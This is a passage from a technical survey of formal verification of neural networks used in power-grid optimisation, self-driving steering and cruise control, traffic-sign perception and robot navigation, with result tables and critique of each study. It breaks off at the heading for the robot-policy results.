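Changing the network can also improve the guarantees. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) added the conditions that define an optimal solution to the training objective. The network can then learn from loads without precomputed solutions, because the objective penalises any output that fails the conditions. The researchers measured the worst violations by MILP after training and report that the method can reduce them. However, the penalty applies only at sampled loads, and the worst violations occur at other loads.

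Later work put MILP verification inside the training loop, but *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* describes this as slow and hard to scale, and uses bound propagation instead. During training, a fast version of CROWN computes an upper bound on the worst violation over the whole load range, and the training objective includes that bound. The method handles products of voltages and currents by multiplying range limits together, which is also how STT derives its cuts.

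Two designs have been tried. In the first, a "power network" predicts generator settings, and a conventional solver then works out the voltages and flows. This design keeps supply and demand exactly in balance, but the verifier can't determine the worst line flow because the solver calculates flows by iteration. In the second, a "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas give everything else, so the verifier can check all the limits.

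After training, the researchers ran a binary search with α,β-CROWN. At each step, they used it to try to prove that the violation never exceeds a threshold, then lowered the threshold if the proof succeeded or raised it after a counterexample or a timeout. α,β-CROWN can split cases on quadratic functions as well as ReLUs, but the searches stopped after 100 seconds on the smaller grids and 300 on the larger ones. The results are valid upper bounds, but many are not exact. The table gives the bounds for active generator power in the voltage networks, in per unit (multiples of a reference value).

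| Test grid | Worst of 5,000 test samples, ordinary training | Worst of 5,000 test samples, with penalty | Proved bound, ordinary training | Proved bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118-bus | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300-bus | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793-bus | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The proved bounds fell greatly, while the worst violations in the test samples hardly changed or got worse. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the network becoming easier for α,β-CROWN to bound. If one unit is 100 MW, as is customary for these test grids, 3,820 is about 29 times the 793-bus grid's total nominal load. It is more likely to be a very loose bound than an error the network actually makes. The researchers attribute such figures to loose relaxations and short time limits. The penalty still helps an operator, since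 a bound of 4.66 limits the damage and a bound of 3,820 is too large to be useful.

The results for the power networks are easier to interpret because these networks predict generator output directly. None broke an active power limit in the test samples, but the proved bounds with the penalty ranged from 1.1 to 16.5. These bounds shrank to almost zero when the researchers narrowed the load range, as they should. The bounds for the voltage networks stayed large even on very small ranges, which again suggests that the relaxations are loose.

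An operator can cap a generator setting at its limit but cannot do the same for a line flow or a voltage, so the bounds on line flows and voltages matter more. With the penalty, the researchers proved that no line overloads on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage bound fell from 53 to 0.35, so a voltage could still violate its limit by up to 35% of the nominal value.

Another weakness of the voltage networks is that the voltages they predict imply loads that may differ from those customers actually draw. A proof that all flows stay within their limits is less useful if the flows are for somewhat different loads. On the 793-bus grid, adding the penalty to ordinary training lowered the average match per bus from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. It also lengthened training from 19.9 to 28.3 hours.

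### Level of use

Most of this work is at the first level, experiment only, in which researchers measured the worst errors of networks on standard test grids with simulated loads. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* reaches the second level because the researchers used verification bounds to shape the networks they trained. They say the remaining voltage violation may need to fall further before widespread use. The annual verification competition has also used networks of this kind in a benchmark, ml4acopf.

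Venzke and colleagues also assume that the grid's layout never changes. This would be a problem for a utility, because when a line goes out of service, the flow equations change and the proof about line limits no longer applies. Stiasny and colleagues describe keeping a model valid after such changes as one of the open challenges for machine learning in power systems. None of these studies reports that its networks have been used to run a grid.

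## What has been verified about networks that steer cars and keep their distance?

A network that drives a car works in a closed loop and makes several decisions a second, but exact verifiers work best on a single decision. To show that a car stays safe, researchers therefore also need an argument that connects one decision to the rest of the trip. The earliest study of this kind did not include one.

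### A motion predictor for the highway

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) examines a network that suggests manoeuvres on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration.

Researchers turned to proof because the usual rules for testing safety-critical software do not suit neural networks. Those rules require tests that cover the branches in the code. Every ReLU is a branch, so there are far too many combinations to test. A network with smooth activation functions has no branches, so a single test would satisfy the rule.

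The researchers set out to verify that the network never suggests a large velocity to the left when there is a vehicle on the left, meaning that the mean of the predicted distribution stays below a limit. They first checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. They then wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), using the encoding from *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017), and maximised the leftward velocity on a 12-core cloud machine.

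| Network | Largest velocity to the left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5.4 s |
| 4 layers of 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 4 layers of 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 layers of 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
| 4 layers of 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s |
| 4 layers of 60 | not found | time-out |

The time rose from seconds to 3.7 hours as the network grew from 40 to 200 units, but not steadily. The 100-unit network took a twentieth as long as the 80-unit one. For the largest network, the researchers replaced the maximisation with a yes-or-no question and proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s.

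The 3 m/s limit on sideways speed gives little protection, because a car moving that fast crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds. A limit on the mean is also weak, because a distribution split evenly between 2 m/s to the left and 2 m/s to the right has a mean of zero. The more useful finding in the table is that the networks' worst cases differed by a factor of more than four, even though all the networks learned from the same data. Cheng and colleagues report that some of them failed the safety property.

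### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. The car drove on a highway and an urban arterial road in the CARLA driving simulator, at a constant 20 mph (8.94 m/s). The network controlled only the steering.

Each road had a large "teacher" network and two "students" trained to imitate it, a method called distillation. One student learned from clear conditions only, and the other from clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The four students have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Distillation is meant to produce networks small enough to verify, but the largest student has nearly as many ReLUs as a teacher, which has about 107,000.

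Even the smallest input image contains about 7,000 numbers. Letting each of them vary independently, as studies of local robustness usually do, would be of little use here, because a range wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could take. Ghalan and colleagues instead rendered each view twice from the same position, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog, and blended the two:

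x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The input range is then a line with a single variable, s, which makes the verification much easier.

Only the images at the two ends of this line are rendered, and the rest are blends of them. Fog weakens light exponentially with distance. If full fog lets through 1% of the light from a distant lane marking, fog of half the density lets through 10%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images keeps about 50%. The simulator turns on the headlights after sunset, so an equal blend of day and night shows half-strength headlights in half-strength daylight. The researchers' tests suggest that such differences matter. They first tried a mathematical model of fog that reproduced the rendered images fairly well, but dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog.

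### From a lane margin to a steering tolerance

The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side. To turn this distance into a steering limit, Ghalan and colleagues used a simple model of a car's motion. With speed v and wheelbase L (the distance between the axles), a constant steering error e turns the car at a rate of (v/L)·e. After t seconds its heading is wrong by (v/L)·e·t, and its sideways speed is v times that. Adding this up over T seconds gives a sideways offset of

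y = v²T²e / (2L).

Setting y = 0.668 m, v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s gives e = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network outputs the steering angle as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

The reaction horizon T is how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves its lane. T influences the result most, because the tolerance depends on its square. The researchers fitted T to the highway laps, using the steering bias at which cars began to leave the lane, rather than deriving it from physics. They reused the value on the arterial road. The proofs and laps on the highway therefore agree partly because T was fitted to those laps. But the highway verdicts stay the same over a range of horizons in which the longest is 1.7 times the shortest.

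### What the bound covers

The researchers sampled camera positions along each route, 133 of them on the arterial road. At each position they divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN, a bound propagation method, to bound how far the steering could move from its value in clear conditions. They then averaged these bounds along the lap. A network passed if the average could not exceed 0.0120 in either direction, even with a different s at every position. Each case took a few minutes to verify on one graphics processor, about as long as driving the route in the simulator.

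The bounds are sound but not exact, and dividing the range into more pieces tightens them. With only four pieces, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the tolerance. It should be possible to compute an exact answer for such a narrow input range, because a ReLU network's steering output along a line is a piecewise linear function of s.

Averaging over a whole lap is a more serious weakness than inexact bounds. The tolerance describes an error lasting 1.85 seconds, and the sampled positions are 1.6 seconds apart. Suppose the steering were wrong by five times the tolerance at ten positions in a row and perfect everywhere else. The car would be far out of its lane, but the network would pass because its average error over the 133 positions would be only 0.38 of the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues also tried judging each network by its worst single position, but this rejected networks that drove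 cleanly. The images also all come from a fixed set of positions, and the camera on a car that has begun to drift would record different ones. A pass therefore does not prove that the car stays in its lane, even in the simulator.

Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths of fog at each of 133 positions make 10¹³³ combinations, too many to test by driving. But their calculation treats the positions as independent, so the largest possible average is the average of the largest values at each position. Trying all ten strengths at every position would take only 1,330 runs of the network. The 10¹³³ figure measures coverage only if fog can change freely from one image to the next and the steering at one position doesn't affect the next view. The bound improves on those 1,330 runs by also covering the fog strengths between the ten samples.

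### Verdicts and simulated laps

Each network also ran three simulated laps under each condition. The table leaves out clear conditions, for which the deviation is zero by definition. The margin is 67 cm.

| Road | Training conditions | ReLUs | Tested in | Laps: largest offset | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear | 5,152 | fog | 40 cm | pass |
| Highway | clear | 5,152 | night | left lane | fail |
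| Highway | clear | 5,152 | low sun | left lane | fail |
| Highway | all four | 15,456 | fog | 11 cm | pass |
| Highway | all four | 15,456 | night | 26 cm | pass |
| Highway | all four | 15,456 | low sun | 16 cm | pass |
| Arterial | clear | 50,944 | fog | left lane | fail |
| Arterial | clear | 50,944 | night | left lane | fail |
| Arterial | clear | 50,944 | low sun | left lane | fail |
| Arterial | all four | 101,888 | fog | 59 cm | fail |
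| Arterial | all four | 101,888 | night | 30 cm | fail |
| Arterial | all four | 101,888 | low sun | 67 cm | pass |

Ten of the twelve verdicts match how the network drove in the laps. In the other two, the network drove safely but failed verification. The researchers found specific values of s for each position that push the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so an exact verifier would also have rejected these cases, and loose bounds do not explain the failures.

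The arterial road is a better test than the highway because the horizon came from the highway. The match is less convincing on the arterial road. The one network that passed used up the entire margin in low sun, but at night it failed the bound with more than half the margin left. This network may also be unusually good. The researchers trained sixteen more networks for this road on all four conditions and drove them for 83 laps under a stricter limit, and none passed.

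The study's title refers to failures between the tested conditions. On the arterial road, the average bias of the network trained on clear images was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun, so a check of the rendered images alone would have passed it. But at intermediate strengths, the bias was 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (s = 0.60). Ghalan and colleagues believe this is why the car left its lane on every lap.

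However, those laps took place in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated bias was within the tolerance. A problem at s = 0.41 cannot explain a failure at s = 1. It seems more likely that the averaged criterion missed whatever went wrong at full strength. The fog result is also fragile, because a horizon about a hundredth of a second shorter would bring 1.01 below 1. The low-sun result is more robust, but nobody has yet driven the car at intermediate strengths, which Ghalan and colleagues leave for future work.

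### Cruise control for trips of any length

Proofs that chain copies of the network with a model of the vehicle cover only a fixed number of steps, but cruise control must be safe however long the trip lasts. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) reports that such proofs rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability the central obstacle for systems with non-linear motion.

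Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid the chain with a two-step method called VerSAILLE. It starts with a proof about the vehicle, involving no neural network, that determines which decisions are safe. A verifier then checks that the network makes only those decisions.

In their example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, c the speed at which it is closing, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between two decisions. The car needs a distance of c²/(2B) to brake to the speed of the car in front. It can therefore still avoid a collision if

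p > 0 and p ≥ c²/(2B).

The proof shows that if this condition holds at one decision and the controller picks a permitted acceleration, the condition still holds at the next decision and the cars do not touch in between. Full braking is always permitted. Holding the current speed is permitted only if enough room will remain afterwards (p − T·c > c²/(2B)), and a similar formula covers other accelerations. By induction, a car that starts with enough room and always picks permitted accelerations never crashes.

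Teuber and colleagues write this proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and check it with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. Another tool turns the list of permitted accelerations into a formula. The network's output must then satisfy this formula for every p and c that leave enough room to brake. This property covers a single pass through the network, and the induction extends it to unlimited time.

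The researchers set the braking rate B to 100 and the time step T to 0.1 seconds. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the car needs a distance of 25²/200 = 3.125 to brake, so it is still safe. If it holds its speed for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and a crash is unavoidable. The network therefore has to brake immediately. The verifier found a network that made a fatal mistake close to this state.

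Ordinary exact verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't handle the c² in the formula. Teuber and colleagues replace the curve with straight segments that leave out no possible counterexample, then pass the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. The verifier returns regions that may contain counterexamples. Within each region the network is a single linear function, so an SMT solver can check the original formula with only the network's two inputs as variables. The procedure is exact apart from rounding errors.

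The researchers tested networks with two and four layers of 64 ReLUs on a laptop, and each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds. The larger network made unsafe decisions on about 3% of its inputs, some of which led to crashes in simulation. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds they could prove it safe for unlimited time, except at gaps below 0.08, where they suggest a backup controller that brakes. That proof took 124 seconds. Six general-purpose solvers, given up to 12 hours, could not decide the same problem. Of the four closed-loop tools they tried, only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that 0.009% of the states are safe for a tenth of a second.

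The vehicle model is much simpler than real traffic. In the model, the car in front never brakes, although braking ahead is what cruise control most needs to handle. If the units are metres and seconds, the assumed braking is about ten times as strong as a real car's.

### A car in front that can brake

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, removed the first of these simplifications. In their model of a single highway lane, the other car can brake or accelerate at any moment, and the network chooses whether its own car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The safety condition now compares where the two cars would stop if the front car braked as hard as possible and the rear car braked with the weakest force its brakes might deliver.

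The researchers could not apply their proof to the networks that came with the case study, because "brake" in the simulator's default set-up lowers a target speed instead of applying the brakes. If a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 "brakes", its target drops to 15 and it still speeds up. They therefore trained their own network. The verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions with unsafe decisions. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. They produced 3,593 crashes when the car in front braked hard, which had hardly ever happened in training.

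Prebet and colleagues added emergency braking to the training of a second network, which had only two layers of 16 units. This network then completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without crashing. Verification took 1.9 hours and still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. This is the clearest evidence in the field that a network can pass all its tests and still behave dangerously, although the counts don't measure how often a driver would meet such states. In 221 of the simulations, the car crashed even when it braked immediately, which the proof about the vehicle rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse.

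Neither network was safe, but Prebet and colleagues also used the formula for permitted decisions as a monitor that checks each decision during the drive and replaces an unsafe one with braking. With a braking car in front, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor needs no proof about the network, so the case for exact verification is weaker wherever a safe fallback such as braking exists. Verification remains useful when there is no obvious fallback, or when engineers want to find faults before the car drives.

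### Level of use

The motion predictor and the steering networks stayed at the first level (experiment only), while the cruise-control work reached the second. Teuber and colleagues retrained a network on its counterexamples until the proof succeeded almost everywhere. Prebet and colleagues replaced a network that had failed, but the replacement also failed. None of these researchers reports running a verified network in a physical car. Ghalan and colleagues add that their certificates do not approve a vehicle for road use and could form only one part of a manufacturer's safety case.

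## What has been verified about networks that recognise roads, signs and obstacles?

The cruise-control networks had only two inputs, and a short formula separated safe states from dangerous ones. A network that takes a colour camera image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and nobody can write a formula for which input values show a pedestrian.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran into both problems with a network from the car maker Audi (*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, 2019). They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends sharply to the right. The steering condition is a simple limit on the output, but no formula in terms of pixels expresses "the road bends sharply to the right". If that condition is dropped and every pixel can take any value, the verifier always finds a counterexample, but the image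 is so unlike a real one that experts reject it.

Researchers mostly use two substitutes for the missing formula. One is local robustness, which considers only the images within a small distance of a single photograph. The other is to verify only the last layers of the network, over the values that reached those layers in training. *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes the rarer option of training a second network to generate an image from a few quantities that describe the scene. The verifier can then search over those quantities, but its proof covers only the generated images, not photographs.

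### Two signs at once

A property also doesn't need the formula if it places no condition on the image. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) asked whether any image could make a traffic-sign network report both a stop sign and a priority-road sign with high confidence. Their networks were binarised, meaning that every weight and unit output is +1 or −1. Each unit counts how many of its inputs agree with its weights, and it outputs +1 if at least half do. The researchers could therefore turn the network into a logic circuit and give it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether true/false variables can satisfy a logical formula. The method is exact, and it makes no rounding errors because it only counts.

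The smaller network had 2,352 on/off inputs and three hidden layers of 500 units. Its confidence in a sign was the share of the last 500 values that matched that sign's weights. On an 18-core machine, the solver proved in 31 minutes that no image gives both signs 95% confidence. It found an image that gives both 40%, but had not resolved the 60% case after 90 minutes.

The proof is weaker than it looks, because comparing the weights of the last layer would probably have given the same answer without a search. If an image gave both signs 95%, at most 25 of the 500 values would disagree with the stop sign's weights, and at most 25 with the priority sign's. The two sets of weights could then differ in at most 50 places, whereas two unrelated sets would differ in about 250. The 40% result is not alarming, since values chosen by coin toss would agree with about half of each sign's weights. Results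 for the thresholds in between would be more informative, but the solver ran out of time on them.

Units in the same layer often share part of their weights, and counting that part only once halved most solving times. It also allowed the solver to handle a network with three layers of 1,000 units, although it found only counterexamples for that network, at thresholds of up to 40%.

### Small changes and pieces of tape

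Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, tested the local robustness of binarised traffic-sign networks on colour images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels. The best network labelled 96% of German test signs correctly. Each instance limited how far any pixel value could change, with limits from 1 to 15 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. In the 2023 verification competition, seven tools had eight minutes for each of 45 instances, and none proved any network robust on any image. The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 39 instances. Nine instances had the one-step limit and it found no counterexample for only six overall, so at least three of its counterexamples change no pixel value by more than one step. Four tools gave a total of nine wrong answers or invalid counterexamples.

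Changing every pixel slightly is an odd model of what happens to a road sign, which is more likely to have tape or dirt on it. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, verify networks against a patch that may lie anywhere on the image. They build the patch out of extra ReLU layers in front of the network, so that Marabou can handle the combination. If the patch covers k rows starting at position a, the degree to which it covers row i is

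rᵢ = max(0, 1 − max(0, a − i) − max(0, i + 1 − a − k)).

For a two-row patch at a = 3, this gives 1 for rows 3 and 4 and 0 for all others. At a = 3.5, rows 3 and 5 each get 0.5, because the patch covers half of each. A similar formula gives cⱼ for column j, and max(0, rᵢ + cⱼ − 1) measures how much the patch covers the pixel in row i and column j. The last added layer blends the patch colour into the original pixel by that amount.

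When the patch has a fixed size and colour, the verifier only has to search over the two coordinates of its position. The steering study narrowed its search in a similar way by varying only the strength of the fog. To save more time, Guo and colleagues split the range of positions into parts and check the most likely wrong labels first. In one of their examples, a single-colour patch of 3 × 3 pixels turns a speed-limit sign into "30 km/h". However, the networks were simple. Postovan and Erașcu point out that they had no convolutions, had between 70 and 1,300 units and learned only some of the signs. More recent work on traffic signs also uses small images. The sign classifier in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes images of 32 × 32 pixels and has 24,704 ReLUs.

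### A Lego road in Maynooth

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by a university group in Maynooth, Ireland, to verify its own navigation network. The group used a small robot car to photograph a road made of Lego plates, and marked the centre of the track in 385 images. The network takes a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels and returns the coordinates of that centre. It has 234,136 parameters and about 16,000 ReLUs. The group tried to verify local robustness, meaning that if no pixel changes by more than ε, neither coordinate moves by more than δ.

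They first tried to train this property into the network by adding a penalty to the training objective, as in the power-flow studies:

total loss = prediction error + λ · penalty.

To compute a penalty from a logical statement, they replaced "and" with the minimum of two truth values and "or" with the maximum. A statement could then be partly true, and training could gradually increase its truth value. For each training image, they used gradient search to look for the change within ε that most violated the property, and applied the penalty to the changed image. A separate procedure adjusted λ during training. After training, the network satisfied the property far more often on such images, but they still needed a verifier because gradient search can miss violations.

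| Verifier | Outcome |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | unsuitable without changes, because the network returns coordinates instead of a label |
| Marabou | would not install through the shared interface they used |
| Reluplex | rejected the network's layers |
| BaB | rejected the network's layers |
| nnenum | stopped with an error |
| ERAN | "unknown" after 5 seconds |
| NNV | output bounds too wide to be useful |

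NNV proved nothing about either the ordinary network or the one with the penalty. At ε = 0.001, it could only place the track centre between columns 9 and 107 of 112 for the ordinary network, and between columns 8 and 107 for the other. At ε = 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. If the scaled pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, which is less than an ordinary camera can record.

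These bounds may be loose, and no tool produced a counterexample. The bounds therefore don't show that the network is sensitive to small changes, although Bukhari and colleagues take them as a sign that it is.

Most of the obstacles were limits of the software rather than the mathematics. The network used max pooling, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring values, and ended in tanh, a smooth function that many verifiers don't support. But ReLUs can reproduce max pooling exactly, just as they reproduced the smallest margin in the power-flow work. Tanh always increases, so a limit on its output is equivalent to a limit on its input, and the verifier can leave tanh out. The power-flow studies had already used α,β-CROWN on networks that output quantities. Even so, a group with expertise in formal methods could not get an answer from any of seven tools, which suggests how hard they were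 to use in 2024. A tool that accepted the network might still have run out of time.

### Proving only the last layers

In the Audi study, Cheng and colleagues analysed only the network's last layers, which do not take pixels as input. The network is a standby for the main system and computes the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. Its early layers turn the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called features, from which the last layers compute the output. The researchers trained a small extra network, the characteriser, to detect from these features whether the road bends sharply to the right. They then used a MILP solver to search for feature values for which the characteriser reports a right bend and the driving network steers far left. Every image produces some set of feature values, so if no such values exist, no image can cause this error.

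This search is too pessimistic if the features can take any value, so the researchers limited each feature to its range in the training images, which came from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. These ranges were often still too wide. For example, if two features each vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1 in the data, separate ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. In some cases, the researchers therefore also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring features.

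With these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on at such bends, and they suspect the cause is a flaw in the network itself. They did not publish the size of the verified layers or the solving times.

The proof applies only if each new image produces features within the recorded limits, so a runtime monitor has to check the features while the car drives and raise a warning if any fall outside them. A warning means only that the proof does not apply to that image, and the car still needs a safe way to respond. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, argue that perception systems need such monitors as well as verification and testing during design.

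The characteriser must also be right, and the monitor can't check that. Cheng and colleagues allow for mistakes by weakening the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images in which the characteriser misses a right bend. Because γ is a share of all images, not just those with bends, the guarantee can look stronger than it is. If one image in twenty shows a sharp right bend and the characteriser misses a tenth of those, γ is 0.5%. The guarantee is then 99.5%, although a tenth of the bends fall outside the proof.

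For some properties no characteriser worked. When the researchers tried to recognise vehicles in neighbouring lanes from the late features, they did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to find the next waypoint discards information it doesn't need for that task. This is a serious limitation, because other vehicles are among the most important things for a safety property to cover.

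The solver is exact, but the method as a whole is sound only under these two conditions. It is also incomplete, because a counterexample is a list of feature values and there may be no image that produces them.

### Keeping a proof up to date

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, used the same approach on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track by camera. They used ReluVal, a tool based on interval analysis, to verify the layers after the convolutions. Whenever an image from the track produced a feature value outside the recorded range, they widened the range and had to renew the proof.

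Most of the old proof usually remains valid after such a change. The proof consists of a range for each layer, and if the values from the new inputs are still within the old range after two layers, the rest of the proof holds. In the researchers' example, a unit had an old range of 0 to 12. Interval arithmetic on the wider inputs gave an upper bound of 12.4, which is outside that range, but an exact calculation showed that the unit can reach only 6.2, so the old range still holds.

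On the car, renewing the proof after the range was widened took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the original time. Renewing it after further training had changed the weights took between 4.2% and 37.5%, counting only the longest of several checks that could run in parallel. Cheng and Yan give no times in seconds. The savings matter because engineers keep retraining perception networks. However, each widening also means that the car had just driven on an image its proof did not cover.

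### What a proof about one image is worth

A robustness proof for one camera frame usually does not cover the next. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves almost half a metre between frames. The edge of a sign shifts by a pixel or more, and a white pixel may turn red. Some of its colour values then change by well over 100 steps, while the largest range in the traffic-sign tests was 15. Bukhari and colleagues concede that local proofs give no real guarantee for unseen data.

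*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) calls a proof of correct driving an unrealistic aim because obstacle detection has no complete formal specification. Proofs can instead contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents a toolbox for building such arguments. Formal verification is one of its ten kinds of evidence, alongside measures of data coverage and tests with haze and noise.

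In their example, two image-processing modules find the vehicles ahead and the lane, and a third network then chooses which vehicle the cruise control should follow. This network receives up to ten boxes, and the property to verify is that it never chooses an empty one. Verification works best on properties like this, which an engineer can write exactly without referring to pixels. However, the proof would hold even if the detector had missed the car in front, so it doesn't cover detection, the hardest part of the system.

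A user who only wants counterexamples doesn't need an exact verifier, since a gradient search often finds them faster, although others defend verification as a way to find faults. Exactness is useful when the property holds, but none of the 45 traffic-sign instances was confirmed to hold. Exact verification is mostly infeasible for full-size object detectors, according to *ROSAR* (2024), which describes a retraining method for networks that find objects in sonar images. Its property requires that a detected object keep its class and a high enough score under small changes, so a network could satisfy it and still report the object in the wrong place.

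### From the laboratory to the road

The traffic-sign and Lego studies are at the first level of use. The model car is at the third level, a hardware prototype, but its verification used interval analysis of the network's last layers instead of an exact proof about the whole network.

The strongest claim concerns Audi. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg write that a proprietary version of their toolbox improved the quality of a highway component for level-3 driving, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. They don't say which of the ten kinds of evidence led to the improvement or whether the component went on sale, so this isn't a documented case of a proof changing a product.

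*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes a later use of the toolbox on a detector of pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. The detector outperformed the older system in a working tunnel, but its developers skipped formal verification because they could not write suitable properties for it. In noise tests its confidence fell by 95% on average, so the team trained new models on noisy images and chose the one that best withstood camera faults. The safety case for a pedestrian braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) also relies on testing. The detector alone raised too many false alarms to meet its requirement, and the developers added a second network that rejects unfamiliar images.

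## Can a robot's learned navigation policy be proved free of collisions and endless loops?

The network in a small robot that measures distances with laser beams is much easier to verify than one in a car with a camera, because it has only a handful of inputs and each has a physical meaning. An engineer can write "there is an obstacle straight ahead" as a range for one input.

Most of this research concerns mapless navigation, in which the robot must reach a goal without a map of its surroundings. At every step, a small network receives the direction and distance of the goal, along with the distances that a laser sensor (lidar) measures in a few directions, and picks the next move. Developers train these policies by deep reinforcement learning, in which the network tries moves in a simulator and an algorithm gradually adjusts its weights using rewards for progress and penalties for crashes.

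In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues checked 780 policies for the Turtlebot 3, a research robot about 19 cm tall. Each network has nine inputs: seven lidar distances, measured 30° apart with a range of one metre, and the goal's direction and distance. The inputs feed into two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each. The largest of three outputs determines whether the robot moves 5 cm forward, turns 30° left or turns 30° right. An earlier design had 64 units per layer and five moves, but the researchers found that the smaller one did about as well and was easier to verify.

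The robot's policies were trained with three algorithms. DDQN learns a score for every possible move, while Reinforce directly adjusts the policy towards moves that earned rewards. PPO also adjusts the policy, but uses a second network to judge the moves and limits how much each update can change the policy. Each algorithm produced 260 policies, one at each of five stages of training from 52 random starting points. All 780 reached the goal in at least 96% of training runs, so the success rate was no basis for preferring one over another.

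### Writing collisions and loops as queries

To look for a forward collision, the researchers asked Marabou for inputs that meet four conditions at once:

- The reading straight ahead is between 0.135 and 0.185 m.
- The other six readings are between 0.2 and 1 m.
- The goal is in any direction, but not already within reach.
- The "forward" output is larger than the other two.

The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so it can't read less than 0.135 m, and a reading of 0.185 m leaves room for just one step. The second condition ensures that the robot has space to turn. Any solution is therefore a case where the robot drives at an obstacle it could have avoided. Two more queries place the obstacle 30° to the left or right of straight ahead.

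Loops involve several moves, and the query needs one copy of the network for each move. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right and then left, which returns it to its first position with the same readings. The policy always produces the same output for the same input, so the robot repeats the two turns forever. Two copies are enough to detect this. In a full cycle, the robot turns the same way twelve times, which adds up to 360°, so the query needs twelve copies.

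The inputs to all twelve copies of the network must represent the same surroundings. Amir and colleagues ensured this by setting the angle between the beams equal to the turning angle. When the robot turns right, an obstacle that was straight ahead is then one beam to the left. The readings change from l1, …, l7 to l2, …, l8, so only l8 is new. Over a full circle, the 84 distance inputs of the twelve copies reduce to 12 independent numbers. The number of ReLUs still grows from 32 to 384, which raises the worst-case number of on/off combinations from about 4 × 10⁹ to 4 × 10¹¹⁵.

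This method works only for turns. When the robot moves forward, every beam hits a different point, and the new distances depend on the shapes of unmapped obstacles. The researchers could therefore check twelve moves in a row for loops but only one move for collisions.

### Results for the 780 policies

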